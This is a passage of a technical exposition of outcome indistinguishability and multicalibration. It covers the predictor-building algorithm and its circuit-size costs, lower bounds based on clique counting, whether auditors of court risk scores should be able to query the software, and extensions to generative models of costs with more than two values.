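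Their argument uses averages. Suppose the total weighted error is at most 0.0005, and a group makes up 5% of the population. The average error within the group is then at most 0.0005 / 0.05 = 0.01. At most a tenth of the group can have an error above 0.1, since otherwise the average would be above 0.01. The definition allows this, so a tolerance of 0.0005 is enough. This is ten times the 0.00005 that the 2020 theorem requires for the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The factor of ten is the number of bins, which no longer affects the tolerance when one distinguisher covers all the slices of a group.

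### Choosing the group after seeing the prediction

Each distinguisher so far checks one fixed group. The group a distinguisher checks can also depend on the prediction. Dwork, Lin and colleagues show how much stronger such a distinguisher can be with an example that we can describe using hospitals.

Suppose there are 100 hospitals with 100 patients each, and each hospital ranks its patients from 1 to 100. In hospital $k$, the patients ranked 1 to $k$ die and the others survive. The predictor gives everyone in hospital $k$ a risk of $k/100$, which is the hospital's death rate. The collection contains 100 groups, and group $k$ consists of the patients ranked 1 to $k$ in hospital $k$.

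A test that checks only one of these groups can find errors in only one hospital, so its advantage is at most 0.005, attained at hospital 50. But a distinguisher can infer the patient's hospital from the prediction and then check whether the patient's rank correctly indicates the outcome. It outputs 1 on every real case and on about two thirds of simulated cases, so its advantage is about 1/3.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues call the stronger condition strict multicalibration. It requires the predictor to be accurate on most slices of the population for all groups at once, whereas ordinary multicalibration permits every slice to be wrong for a different group. They argue that permitting this would be undesirable if people used multicalibration to certify that a predictor is fair. The original definition, with its tolerance relative to the group, would also reject this predictor if it counted groups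 as small as group 50, where everyone dies but the prediction is 0.5.

A multicalibrated predictor becomes strictly multicalibrated after sufficiently coarse rounding, though with a larger tolerance. The new tolerance is at most the old one times the number of possible rounded predictions, plus the largest change from rounding. If we round the hospital predictions to the midpoints of ten bins, this bound is 10 × 0.005 + 0.05 = 0.10. Each prediction then covers about ten hospitals, and no single group in the collection accounts for much of the error.

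But rounding does not repair the predictions. A patient's hospital and rank are still in the record, so a distinguisher that reads both can still answer 1 on every real case and about two thirds of simulated ones. Strict multicalibration no longer detects the fault because this distinguisher uses many groups for the same prediction. To rule out the distinguisher, the collection would have to include the union of the 100 groups, which contains all patients whose rank is at most their hospital's number. Membership in this set is easy to compute, so a collection defined by a limit on computation would probably include it.

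### What "equivalent" means

The translation adds little computation, so simple groups give distinguishers that can be run in practice. Suppose a circuit with 1,000 gates decides whether a person belongs to $S$. The distinguisher $A_S$ needs one more gate, an AND that combines the result with the outcome. The distinguisher $A_{S,u}$ must also compare the prediction with $u$, which takes a few gates when there are ten bins, because four bits are enough to record the prediction. In the other direction, we turn a circuit for the distinguisher $A$ into one for $S_{A,b,u}$ by fixing its outcome input to $b$ and its prediction input to $u$, which needs no additional gates.

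The translation increases the number of tests moderately. With ten bins, 1,000 groups give 10,000 distinguishers, and 1,000 distinguishers give 20,000 groups. Translating back and forth does not keep adding new tests. If we turn a group $S$ into the distinguisher $A_{S,u}$ and then back into groups, we get $S$ itself for outcome 1 and midpoint $u$, and the empty set in every other case.

Dwork and colleagues call sample-access OI and multicalibration equivalent because each can be used to enforce the other. For every class of distinguishers, there is a collection of groups, about as easy to compute, such that multicalibration on the groups gives sample-access OI for the class. For every collection of groups, there is also a class of distinguishers such that sample-access OI for the class gives multicalibration on the groups. The tolerance changes when we convert either way, but it never depends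 on how complicated Nature is. An algorithm that produces multicalibrated predictors can therefore be used to achieve sample-access OI, once we give it the right groups.

The OI guarantee that follows from multicalibration depends on the collection of groups. The constant predictor of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for men and women, but the distinguisher that looks at smokers has an advantage of 0.10 against it.

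Most of the proof still holds when distinguishers may query the predictor about other people. For a fixed predictor, the advantage of $A$ still depends only on the errors among the people it accepts with each outcome. But whether $A$ accepts a person can now depend on the predictions for many others, so the sets $S_{A,b}$ can change with the predictor in ways that a few midpoints $u$ cannot describe. We cannot list the groups in advance, and recognising their members may require running the predictor many times. This construction therefore gives no fixed collection on which multicalibration is equivalent to oracle-access or code-access OI, and constructing predictors that satisfy these notions requires a method that works with the distinguishers directly.

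## Building an indistinguishable predictor, and the cost when distinguishers can inspect it

Dwork and colleagues give one algorithm that constructs OI predictors at all four levels of access. It starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. In each round it looks for a distinguisher in the class whose advantage against the current predictor is above $\varepsilon$, and shifts the predictions to reduce that advantage. When no such distinguisher remains, the current predictor satisfies OI by definition, and the algorithm returns it.

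Let $p^{(t)}$ be the predictor after $t$ rounds and $A$ the distinguisher that the search has found. The shift depends on two quantities:

$$\Delta=\Pr[A(i,o^*_i;p^{(t)})=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;p^{(t)})=1],\qquad \delta(i)=A(i,1;p^{(t)})-A(i,0;p^{(t)}).$$

$\Delta$ is the advantage with its sign kept. The number $\delta(i)$ is the factor from the previous section that is 1, −1 or 0 depending on how the outcome affects $A$'s answer about person $i$. The new prediction is

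$$p^{(t+1)}_i=p^{(t)}_i+\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\delta(i),$$

except that the algorithm replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1.

We can run the algorithm on the four types of patient from the previous section, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a class containing the distinguisher that answers 1 for smokers who die. As calculated there, $\Delta=0.10$ against the constant predictor. Since $\delta$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the algorithm adds 0.05 to the predictions for smokers.

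| Type of patient | True risk | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who smoke | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Women who smoke | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Women who do not smoke | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Men who do not smoke | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared distance to $p^*$ | | 0.08 | 0.07125 |

The round worsens the prediction for women who smoke, since 0.50 was correct, but the gain for men who smoke is larger, so the mean squared distance to Nature's predictor falls.

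The same distinguisher now has an advantage of 0.075, which is still too large. After two more rounds, the prediction for smokers is about 0.62 and the advantage is 0.042. If the class contains no other distinguisher, the algorithm stops there. It will never separate men who smoke from women who smoke unless some distinguisher in the class also uses the patient's sex.

### Why the algorithm stops

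With oracle or code access, the distinguishers need a predictor to query, but the algorithm also needs the distinguishers to build that predictor. Dwork and colleagues avoid this circularity by running the distinguishers against the current predictor in every round, so the answers to the queries can change from round to round. For example, suppose a distinguisher answers 1 if the patient died and the predictor would give the same patient a lower risk as a non-smoker. It never answers 1 against the constant predictor, so it has no advantage. After the first round, it answers 1 for every smoker who died, and its advantage is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.55) = 0.075. The algorithm therefore has to check the whole class again after every shift.

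The target does not move, however. The proof measures progress by the mean squared distance to Nature's predictor,

$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*_i-p_i)^2\bigr].$$

Nobody can compute $\phi$, and the algorithm never uses it. Replacing a prediction above 1 with 1, or one below 0 with 0, only brings it closer to $p^*_i$, so we can ignore that step and expand the square:

$$\phi(p^{(t)})-\phi(p^{(t+1)})\;\ge\;\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*_i-p^{(t)}_i)\,\delta(i)\bigr]-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(i)^2\bigr].$$

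The first expectation equals $\Delta$. The previous section derived this identity for distinguishers that see only the record and the outcome, and it holds at every level of access, because within one round the predictor is fixed and every query has a fixed answer. The second expectation is at most 1. The distance therefore falls by at least

$$\Delta^2-\frac{\Delta^2}{4}=\frac{3\Delta^2}{4}>\frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

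in every round. In the example the guarantee is 0.0075, and the actual fall was 0.00875 because the shift affected only half of the population.

Since $\phi$ stays between 0 and 1, there are at most $4/(3\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is 133 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Starting the predictor at 1/2 improves the constant, because its initial error is then at most 1/2, so $\phi$ starts at 1/4 or less and 33 rounds are enough. Shifting by $\Delta$ instead of $\Delta/2$ would reduce $\phi$ by at least $\Delta^2$ per round and bring the limit below 25. Dwork and colleagues need only the order of magnitude, $1/\varepsilon^2$.

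This limit does not depend on the number of individuals, the number of distinguishers or the complexity of $p^*$. The algorithm learns about Nature only through the advantages, which it can estimate from real cases and cases it simulates. The amount of data it needs for this grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers.

### How large the predictor becomes

The finished predictor must repeat every shift for each new patient, so its circuit contains the distinguishers the algorithm found. Suppose each distinguisher has $s$ gates. To compute $\delta(i)$, the circuit runs $A$ twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0. The multiplication, addition and cut-off take at most another $s$ gates under the assumptions of Dwork and colleagues.

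For no-access and sample-access distinguishers, each round therefore adds about $3s$ gates. Sample-access distinguishers also need the current prediction for the patient, but the circuit has already computed it. The total is $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ gates. With 1,000-gate distinguishers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the circuit has about 100,000 gates after 33 rounds.

Queries about other people change this. A distinguisher that asks about the same patient ten years older needs the predictor's output for a different record, so the circuit must contain another copy of the whole current predictor. With $q$ queries per distinguisher, the two runs of $A$ require $2q$ copies, and the patient's own prediction requires one more. The size $s^{(t)}$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

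$$s^{(t+1)}\le 3s+(2q+1)\,s^{(t)}.$$

The predictor thus grows by a factor of about $2q+1$ in each round, to a total size of $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. With ten queries, 1,000 gates and 33 rounds, that is about $10^{47}$ gates. A table listing Nature's probability for every possible record would also pass every distinguisher, and it would be smaller for records shorter than roughly 150 bits, so the bound is informative only for longer records.

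When distinguishers have access to the predictor's code, the resources the predictor requires depend on how much computation the distinguishers may use on that code. Let $n$ be the length of the code.

| What the distinguishers may do | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| See the record and outcome, with or without the prediction | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Make $q$ queries | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
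| Read the code, with about $\sqrt{n}$ extra gates | $O(s/\varepsilon^4)$ |
| Read the code, with a number of gates polynomial in $n$ | $s^{2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

Distinguishers with only $\sqrt{n}$ extra gates cannot run the predictor or even read all of its code, and they increase its size only moderately. If they have enough gates to run the code $q$ times, the bound is close to the one for $q$ queries, with additional factors for encoding and decoding the program. The doubly exponential bound applies to distinguishers whose number of gates may be any fixed polynomial in $n$. Each round raises the predictor's size to a fixed power, and the longer code allows larger distinguishers in the next round. If each round squared the size, a predictor with 1,000 gates would have $10^6$ gates after one round and $10^{48}$ after four.

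### Queries made in advance, and boards that read several files

Queries cause this growth only if they depend on the case. The lunchtime board asks all its questions before the file arrives and keeps $t$ bits of notes, so it is no stronger than $2^t$ sample-access distinguishers, one for each possible set of notes, with the notes built in. Building in the notes does not enlarge a circuit, and the predictor's size does not depend on the number of distinguishers, so $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ gates are still enough. This holds even if the board spends unlimited time on its examination, as long as its findings fit into $t$ bits.

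In the construction, the predictor can store the notes as constants because they are the same for every patient. The answer to a question about this patient at a greater age varies from patient to patient, so the predictor has to compute it each time. The lunchtime board still needs to see the prediction for the patient in the file, since without it the board could do no more than a no-access distinguisher.

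The same algorithm also handles boards that read several files at once if we run it with a smaller tolerance. By the earlier file-by-file argument, a board reading $m$ files has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ if no single-file distinguisher has more than $\varepsilon/m$. For 20 files and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tolerance per file is 0.005, and the limit on the number of rounds rises from 33 to 13,333. With sample access, the predictor becomes 400 times larger, or about 40 million gates in the example, while with oracle access the factor of 400 appears in the exponent of its size.

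### A ladder of hard functions

Dwork and colleagues show that no construction can avoid the exponential growth in general, provided that a certain counting problem is as hard as it seems. Their proof describes a population in which any predictor that passes the tests of certain fast distinguishers must solve this problem.

A $k$-clique in a graph is a set of $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another. The population consists of graphs with $n$ vertices, split into levels. On the lowest level the outcome depends on the number of triangles in the graph, on the next level on the number of 4-cliques, and so on up to $k$-cliques. Because the outcome has to be 0 or 1, Nature derives one bit from the count with a method due to Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. The record includes a random selection of binary digit positions, and the outcome is 1 if the sum of the count's digits in those positions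 is odd. Nature is deterministic here, since the graph and the selection fix the outcome. For example, if the count is 6, which is 110 in binary, and the selection is the first and last digits, the sum is 1 and so the outcome is 1.

Each level has a distinguisher that computes the correct bit and answers 1 if the outcome matches it. On real cases from its level, it always answers 1. On simulated ones, it answers 0 with probability equal to the predictor's error, so its advantage is the level's share of the population times the predictor's average error there. If each level holds at least $1/k$ of the population and $\varepsilon$ is $1/(100k)$, a predictor that passes has an average error of at most 0.01 on every level.

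Counting 10-cliques directly would take such a distinguisher far too long. Instead it queries the predictor about 9-cliques, using the formula

$$\#\{j\text{-cliques in }G\}=\frac1j\sum_{v}\#\{(j-1)\text{-cliques among the neighbours of }v\},$$

which holds because the sum counts every $j$-clique once for each of its $j$ vertices. In a graph of four vertices that are all joined, each vertex has three neighbours, which form one triangle. The sum is 4, and dividing by 4 gives the correct number of 4-cliques, 1. The distinguisher asks about $n$ smaller graphs, adds up the answers and divides. This takes about $n^3$ steps, however large the cliques are.

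The distinguisher for triangles counts them itself, so a passing predictor must be right about triangles. The distinguisher for 4-cliques can then use the predictor's answers about triangles, and a passing predictor must be right about 4-cliques too. The argument continues up to $k$-cliques.

The predictor's answers are only approximately right, though. With an average error of 0.01, rounding the prediction to 0 or 1 can give the wrong bit for up to 2% of the graphs on a level. A distinguisher that queries the predictor on $n$ particular graphs could easily get the wrong bit for some of them. Dwork and colleagues solve this with a method that Oded Goldreich and Guy Rothblum published in 2018, which recovers the number of cliques in any graph from answers about a few random-looking graphs. The distinguishers apply it before they rely on an answer. The same method turns a predictor that is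 right about most graphs on the top level into an algorithm that counts $k$-cliques in every graph.

The resulting theorem assumes that, for some constant $\alpha>0$, no randomised algorithm counts $k$-cliques in fewer than about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps. Under this assumption, no predictor that runs substantially faster than $n^{\alpha k}$ satisfies oracle-access OI with $\varepsilon=1/(100k)$ for these distinguishers. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, achieving $\varepsilon=0.001$ would require about $n^5$ steps and $\varepsilon=0.0001$ about $n^{50}$, while every distinguisher takes about $n^3$.

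This is unusual because in pseudorandomness, an imitation modestly larger than the distinguishers can normally fool them, whatever the object being imitated. The same holds for sample-access OI. But when distinguishers can query the predictor, there are choices of Nature that no simple predictor can imitate, even though all the distinguishers are simple.

The exponent in the lower bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$, while the exponent in the construction grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the true exponent could lie anywhere between the two. The theorem also gives no useful bound for a tolerance like 0.1 or 0.01, because it requires $\varepsilon$ of about 0.003 or less. Counting single vertices or edges is easy, so $k$ must be at least 3, and that forces $\varepsilon$ to be this small.

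### Clique counting after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 2020 the assumption about cliques had strong support from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH states that, for some constant $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each.

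ETH also implies a lower bound for finding cliques. Colouring a graph with three colours so that no neighbours match is another form of 3-SAT. Split the $N$ vertices of the graph into $k$ blocks. Make a new graph with a vertex for every valid colouring of every block, and join two colourings of different blocks if together they give no neighbours the same colour. The new graph has at most $k\cdot 3^{N/k}$ vertices, and its $k$-cliques correspond exactly to the valid colourings of the original graph. If an algorithm could find $k$-cliques in $n$-vertex graphs in $n^{\beta k}$ steps, it would colour the original graph in about $3^{\beta N}$ steps. Under ETH, $\beta$ therefore cannot be arbitrarily small.

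In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, ignoring polynomial factors. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists the hardness of finding cliques among the results that had rested on ETH, and points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false. The argument above runs in one direction only. It turns a fast algorithm for cliques into a fast algorithm for colouring, and the new algorithms do not provide the reverse.

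The ideas behind the refutation led to faster clique counting within weeks. The classic method reduces the problem to matrix multiplication and takes about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent for multiplying matrices. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch recounts how OpenAI lowered $\omega$ to 2.25 and then proved that value optimal for arithmetic circuits, which makes the classic bound $n^{0.75k}$. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space*, report that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir have a faster algorithm, which takes $n^{(\omega/3-c)k}$ steps for some constant $c>0$ and all sufficiently large $k$.

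This refutes the conjecture that $n^{\omega k/3}$ is the best possible, but the lower bound of Dwork and colleagues doesn't depend on that conjecture. It requires only some positive $\alpha$, and an exponent of $(\omega/3-c)k$ is still proportional to $k$. The improvement limits $\alpha$ to at most $\omega/3-c$. The assumption would fail only if someone found an algorithm for counting $k$-cliques whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $k$.

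Researchers have already proposed replacing ETH as support with Stefan Szeider's $k\times k$ Clique Hypothesis. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a $k\times k$ grid. Trying every choice takes $k^k$ combinations, and the hypothesis is that no deterministic algorithm solves the problem in $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the hypothesis again rules out finding $k$-cliques in $F(k)\cdot n^{o(k)}$ steps for any function $F$. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues add in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that the new clique algorithm does not contradict the hypothesis, because on such grids the algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent.

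The theorem about OI assumes hardness for randomised algorithms, so it would need a randomised version of Szeider's hypothesis. The hypothesis is also weaker evidence than ETH seemed to be, because it is itself a statement about cliques, whereas the hardness of cliques followed from ETH, which concerns a different and much-studied problem. The assumption behind the lower bound remains plausible, but there is less reason to be confident in it than there was in 2020.

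### A lower bound with a milder assumption

Dwork and colleagues prove another lower bound, which assumes that BPP ≠ PSPACE and does not depend on ETH or on the exact time needed to count cliques. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and PSPACE is the class that algorithms can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.

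This assumption is milder. A program with little memory can count cliques of any size by checking sets of vertices one at a time. If BPP equalled PSPACE, a single polynomial-time algorithm would therefore count $k$-cliques for every $k$, with an exponent that did not grow with $k$, and the clique assumption would be false. Every problem in NP would also have an efficient randomised algorithm. Nobody has proved that BPP and PSPACE differ, and P versus NP is also open, as Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026). The refutation of ETH does not affect the assumption, because the new 3-SAT algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time.

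The proof uses the same step-by-step argument but replaces clique counting with a PSPACE-complete problem that Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan constructed. Like clique counting, their problem lets an algorithm solve larger instances by querying smaller ones, and any instance by querying random ones. The conclusion is that for some Nature and some polynomial-size class of polynomial-time distinguishers, no polynomial-time predictor satisfies oracle-access OI.

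The milder assumption yields a weaker result. The tolerance shrinks as $1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$ for records of $d$ bits, whereas the clique version holds for a constant tolerance. Sampling from this population may also take exponential time. In the clique version, a fast program can generate the population, which makes it a little more plausible that something similar could arise in practice.

### Should auditors be able to query the program?

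Courts in the United States often use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and there is a long-running political debate about how much access outside auditors should have to it. Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors should at the very least be able to query the program, because tests that use only a file of past predictions are much weaker for the same amount of computation. They present their lower bound as the first scientific grounds for giving auditors more access.

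The ladder of graphs supports the claim in principle. A program could be right about everything up to 9-cliques and predict 1/2 for every graph on the level for 10-cliques. An auditor who has only past files and can take only $n^3$ steps cannot count 10-cliques, and the outcomes on that level look like coin tosses. An auditor who can query the program can work out the correct outcomes from the program's answers about 9-cliques. If the eight levels are equally large, this auditor has an advantage of 1/8 × 1/2, or about 0.06.

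It is much less clear that real audits resemble this example. The distinguishers succeed because Nature's outcomes follow an exact rule and because solving each level of the problem helps to solve the next. Reoffending and five-year survival have no obvious reason to follow such a structure. The theorem proves that queries can reveal faults that no equally fast auditor could find in past files, but not how often this would happen with a court's risk scores.

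In the populations the theorem describes, every efficient program fails the audit, so a rule requiring programs to pass would ban every efficient program, including the best one. Regulators would do better to use query audits to find faults than to decide which programs to license. Finding a fault is useful even if the program never passes, because one round of the algorithm then brings its predictions closer to Nature's by a guaranteed amount. With ten queries per distinguisher, three rounds make the program about 9,000 times larger, which is manageable for a program of a thousand gates but a lot for one of a million.

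The lunchtime result affects what kind of access auditors should ask for. If they can question the program without limit at the vendor's office but take away only a short report, they can detect nothing that a larger set of file-only tests would miss. To get the extra power described in the theorem, they need to keep querying the program while they examine individual cases, including on made-up records. The theorem gives no reason to demand the source code as well. The known predictors that withstand code access are larger, but Dwork and colleagues do not prove that they have to be.

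Some simpler reasons for query access need no complexity theory and are probably stronger. An auditor can check how a score would change if a defendant were older or lived elsewhere, and how the program treats kinds of people who rarely appear in the files. These queries show how the program behaves, but auditors still need real outcomes for people of the same kind to tell whether its answers are right.

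## Generative models of outcomes with more than two values, 2021 to 2023

When outcomes are 0 or 1, a single probability describes the whole distribution, so every predictor is also a generative model. This is no longer true when a hospital predicts what its patients will cost, say from nothing up to a cap of $100,000. A patient who always costs $20,000 has the same expected cost as a patient who costs nothing four times in five and $100,000 otherwise. A thousand patients of either kind will cost about $20 million, but if they are all of the second kind, the total will typically differ from that by about a million dollars.

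*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended OI from Bernoulli outcomes, which are 0 or 1, to outcomes with more than two values. It replaces the predictor with a generative outcome model $M$, which gives each individual $i$ a full probability distribution $M(i)$ over the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of possible outcomes. Since a full distribution for everybody can be too much to require, the paper also considers predictors that give only a few statistics, such as the mean and variance of a patient's cost. These statistics alone do not determine how to simulate a cost, and the notions of OI differ in how they address this.

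| Notion | Prediction for each patient | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Generative OI | A full distribution of costs | Costs drawn from it pass every distinguisher |
| Parametric OI | The parameters of a fixed family of distributions | Costs drawn from the family with these parameters pass every distinguisher |
| Existential OI | Some statistics | At least one model with these statistics passes every distinguisher |
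| Oblivious OI | Some statistics | Models with these statistics pass every distinguisher that depends on costs only through the statistics |

### Four notions, one hospital

Generative OI is sample-access OI with $M(i)$ in place of the predicted probability. For every distinguisher $A$ in the class,

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(i,o^*_i;M(i))=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o_i;M(i))=1]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \tilde o_i\sim M(i).$$

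A distinguisher might output 1 when a patient's cost falls in the top tenth of the costs the model predicted for that patient. This happens for 10% of simulated costs. If it happens for 15% of real costs, the distinguisher's advantage is 0.05, and the model understates the risk of high costs. If the model predicted the true distribution for every patient, no distinguisher would have an advantage.

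Parametric OI can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the hospital models each cost with a normal distribution and predicts its mean and variance, but 40% of patients have a cost of exactly zero. A normal distribution with positive variance produces zero with probability zero, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the cost is zero has an advantage of 0.4, whatever means and variances the hospital predicts. If each patient's true distribution belongs to the family, the true parameters satisfy parametric OI. This assumption is weaker than that of an ordinary regression model because it doesn't restrict how the parameters depend on a patient's record, and it always holds for the Bernoulli family when outcomes are 0 or 1.

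For existential OI, suppose the hospital predicts only a mean, $50,000 for everyone. In reality no patient costs more than $50,000, and half cost $25,000 or less. One distinguisher in the class outputs 1 when the cost is at most $50,000, and another outputs 1 when it is at most $25,000. A model in which every patient costs exactly $50,000 has the predicted mean and passes the test at $50,000. A model in which half the patients cost nothing and half cost $100,000 also has this mean and passes the test at $25,000. No model with this mean passes both tests, because if simulated costs never exceed $50,000 and average $50,000, they must all equal $50,000, and none is below $25,000. For any model with the predicted mean, at least one of the two distinguishers has an advantage of at least 1/6. The prediction therefore fails existential OI, as it should, since the true mean is at most $37,500.

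One way to satisfy existential OI is to learn a model that satisfies generative OI and report that model's statistics. Correct statistics always satisfy existential OI, because Nature is itself a model with those statistics.

Oblivious OI restricts the distinguishers instead. A distinguisher is oblivious if, for a given record and prediction, its chance of answering 1 depends on the distribution of the outcome only through the statistic. Suppose the statistic is the mean and the outcome is a cost between $0 and $100,000. A cost that is always $50,000 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be $0 or $100,000, so an oblivious distinguisher must answer 1 equally often in both cases. Similar comparisons show that its chance of answering 1 must change linearly with the cost. For example, it might answer 1 with probability 0.2 at $20,000 and 0.9 at $90,000. A deterministic distinguisher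 answers 1 with probability 0 or 1 at every cost, so it can be oblivious only if it ignores the cost. With only two possible outcomes, there are no intermediate values to constrain, so every distinguisher is oblivious and the binary theory did not need the idea.

The two threshold tests are not oblivious, so if the class contains nothing else, the prediction of $50,000 satisfies oblivious OI. If the straight-line distinguisher is added, and half the patients cost $25,000 and half cost $50,000, the prediction no longer does, because this distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.375 on real costs and 0.5 on simulated ones. The choice of model doesn't affect this result, because an oblivious distinguisher outputs 1 equally often for all models that have the predicted statistics.

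### Learning a full distribution

The learning algorithm for generative OI searches for distinguishers in rounds, like the binary algorithm, but it starts by giving everyone the same prior distribution, such as a uniform one, and corrects the predictions by multiplication. If it finds a distinguisher $A$ that outputs 1 too rarely on simulated outcomes, then for each individual it multiplies the probability of every outcome that $A$ accepts for that individual by $e^{\eta}$ and rescales the distribution to sum to 1. If $A$ outputs 1 too often, the factor is $e^{-\eta}$.

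Suppose there are four possible costs and the distinguisher outputs 1 for patients over 65 whose cost is $40,000 or more. With $\eta=0.2$, the factor is about 1.221, and the prediction for every patient over 65 changes as follows.

| Cost | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| $10,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| $40,000 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.275 |
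| $100,000 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.275 |

The total probability of the accepted costs rises from 0.50 to about 0.55. Predictions for younger patients stay the same, because the distinguisher accepts none of their outcomes. Multiplication never makes a probability negative, but it cannot raise a probability of zero, so the prior must assign positive probability to every cost that can occur.

The proof that the algorithm stops resembles the binary one, but it measures the distance to Nature with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $p^*_i(y)$ for the true probability that individual $i$ has outcome $y$, and $M_i(y)$ for the model's probability. The distance is

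$$\phi(M)=\mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\sum_{y}p^*_i(y)\ln\frac{p^*_i(y)}{M_i(y)}\Bigr],$$

which is zero when the model equals Nature and positive otherwise. Take a round in which $A$ answers 1 too rarely on simulated outcomes, and let $Z(i)$ be the sum by which the algorithm divides when it rescales. The round raises the logarithm of the model's probability by $\eta$ for accepted outcomes and lowers it by $\ln Z(i)$ for all outcomes. The distance therefore falls by

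$$\eta\Pr[A=1\text{ on real cases}]-\mathbb{E}_i[\ln Z(i)].$$

Since $e^{\eta}\le1+\eta+\eta^2$ for $\eta\le1$, and $\ln(1+x)\le x$, the average of $\ln Z(i)$ is at most $\eta\Pr[A=1\text{ on simulated cases}]+\eta^2$, so the fall is at least $\eta$ times the advantage, minus $\eta^2$. With $\eta=\varepsilon/2$, this is more than $\varepsilon^2/4$. The same bound holds for rounds with the factor $e^{-\eta}$.

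A uniform prior over $N$ outcomes starts at a distance of at most $\ln N$, so there are at most $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 554 rounds with four possible costs and 2,763 with a thousand. A prior closer to the truth shortens the process. Hoeffding's lemma gives a sharper bound on $\ln Z(i)$, which allows larger steps of $\eta=4\varepsilon$ and reduces the limit by a factor of eight.

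Like the binary predictor, the finished model repeats every correction for each new patient, so it must represent distributions in a form it can sample from and reweight. With $N$ possible costs, it can use a table of cumulative probabilities. Sampling takes a short search through the table, but reweighting changes all $N$ entries and may run the distinguisher once per entry. With a thousand possible costs and 2,763 rounds, predicting for one patient can take about 2.8 million runs of the distinguisher.

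The amount of data required grows much more slowly than the amount of computation. It is of order $\log N\cdot\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^4$ cases, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of distinguishers. The method can in principle handle a continuous outcome such as cost, but the model then needs a compact way to describe and rescale a density. Dwork and colleagues advise using what is known about the outcomes, such as that their distributions are smooth or sparse.

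The model needs less computation and less data if the distinguishers do not use the predictions as input. The order of the rounds does not matter in that case, and the final probability of outcome $y$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{\eta\,n_i(y)}$, where $n_i(y)$ is the number of rounds that raised it minus the number that lowered it. The model can count these rounds and rescale once. A single sample of order $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ is also enough for all rounds. For a million distinguishers, a thousand outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 1,400 cases instead of 950,000, ignoring constants.

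### Statistics that average correctly

Multicalibration of probabilities works because the average probability in a slice equals the frequency of outcome 1 there, which we can measure. For another statistic, we can compare the predictions with two quantities. One is the average of the individuals' true statistics, which we cannot observe because each patient has only one cost. The other is the statistic of the pooled costs in the slice, which we can estimate from data.

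The variance of the pooled outcomes can differ from the average individual variance. If half the patients in a slice always cost nothing and half always cost $100,000, every individual variance is 0. With $100,000 as the unit, the pooled costs are half 0s and half 1s, so their variance is 1/4. In general, the pooled variance is the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means. If we required the average predicted variance to match the pooled variance, even the true individual variances would fail in this example.

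Dwork and colleagues say that a statistic linearises if the two quantities agree for every population. They prove that a statistic linearises exactly when it is the expected value of some function $r(y)$ of the outcome. The mean linearises, with $r(y)=y$, and so does the second moment, with $r(y)=y^2$. The probability that the cost exceeds $50,000 also linearises, with $r(y)$ equal to 1 above this threshold and 0 otherwise.

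For a statistic $\rho$ that linearises, write $\rho^*_i$ for its true value and $\tilde\rho_i$ for the prediction, and scale both to lie between −1 and 1. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of functions $c(i,v)$ of the record and the prediction, also with values between −1 and 1. The predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if, for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(i,\tilde\rho_i)\,(\rho^*_i-\tilde\rho_i)\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha.$$

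A function that is 1 on one slice of a group and 0 elsewhere gives the error in that slice times the slice's share of the population. With several statistics, $c$ has one component for each.

### The equivalence for statistics

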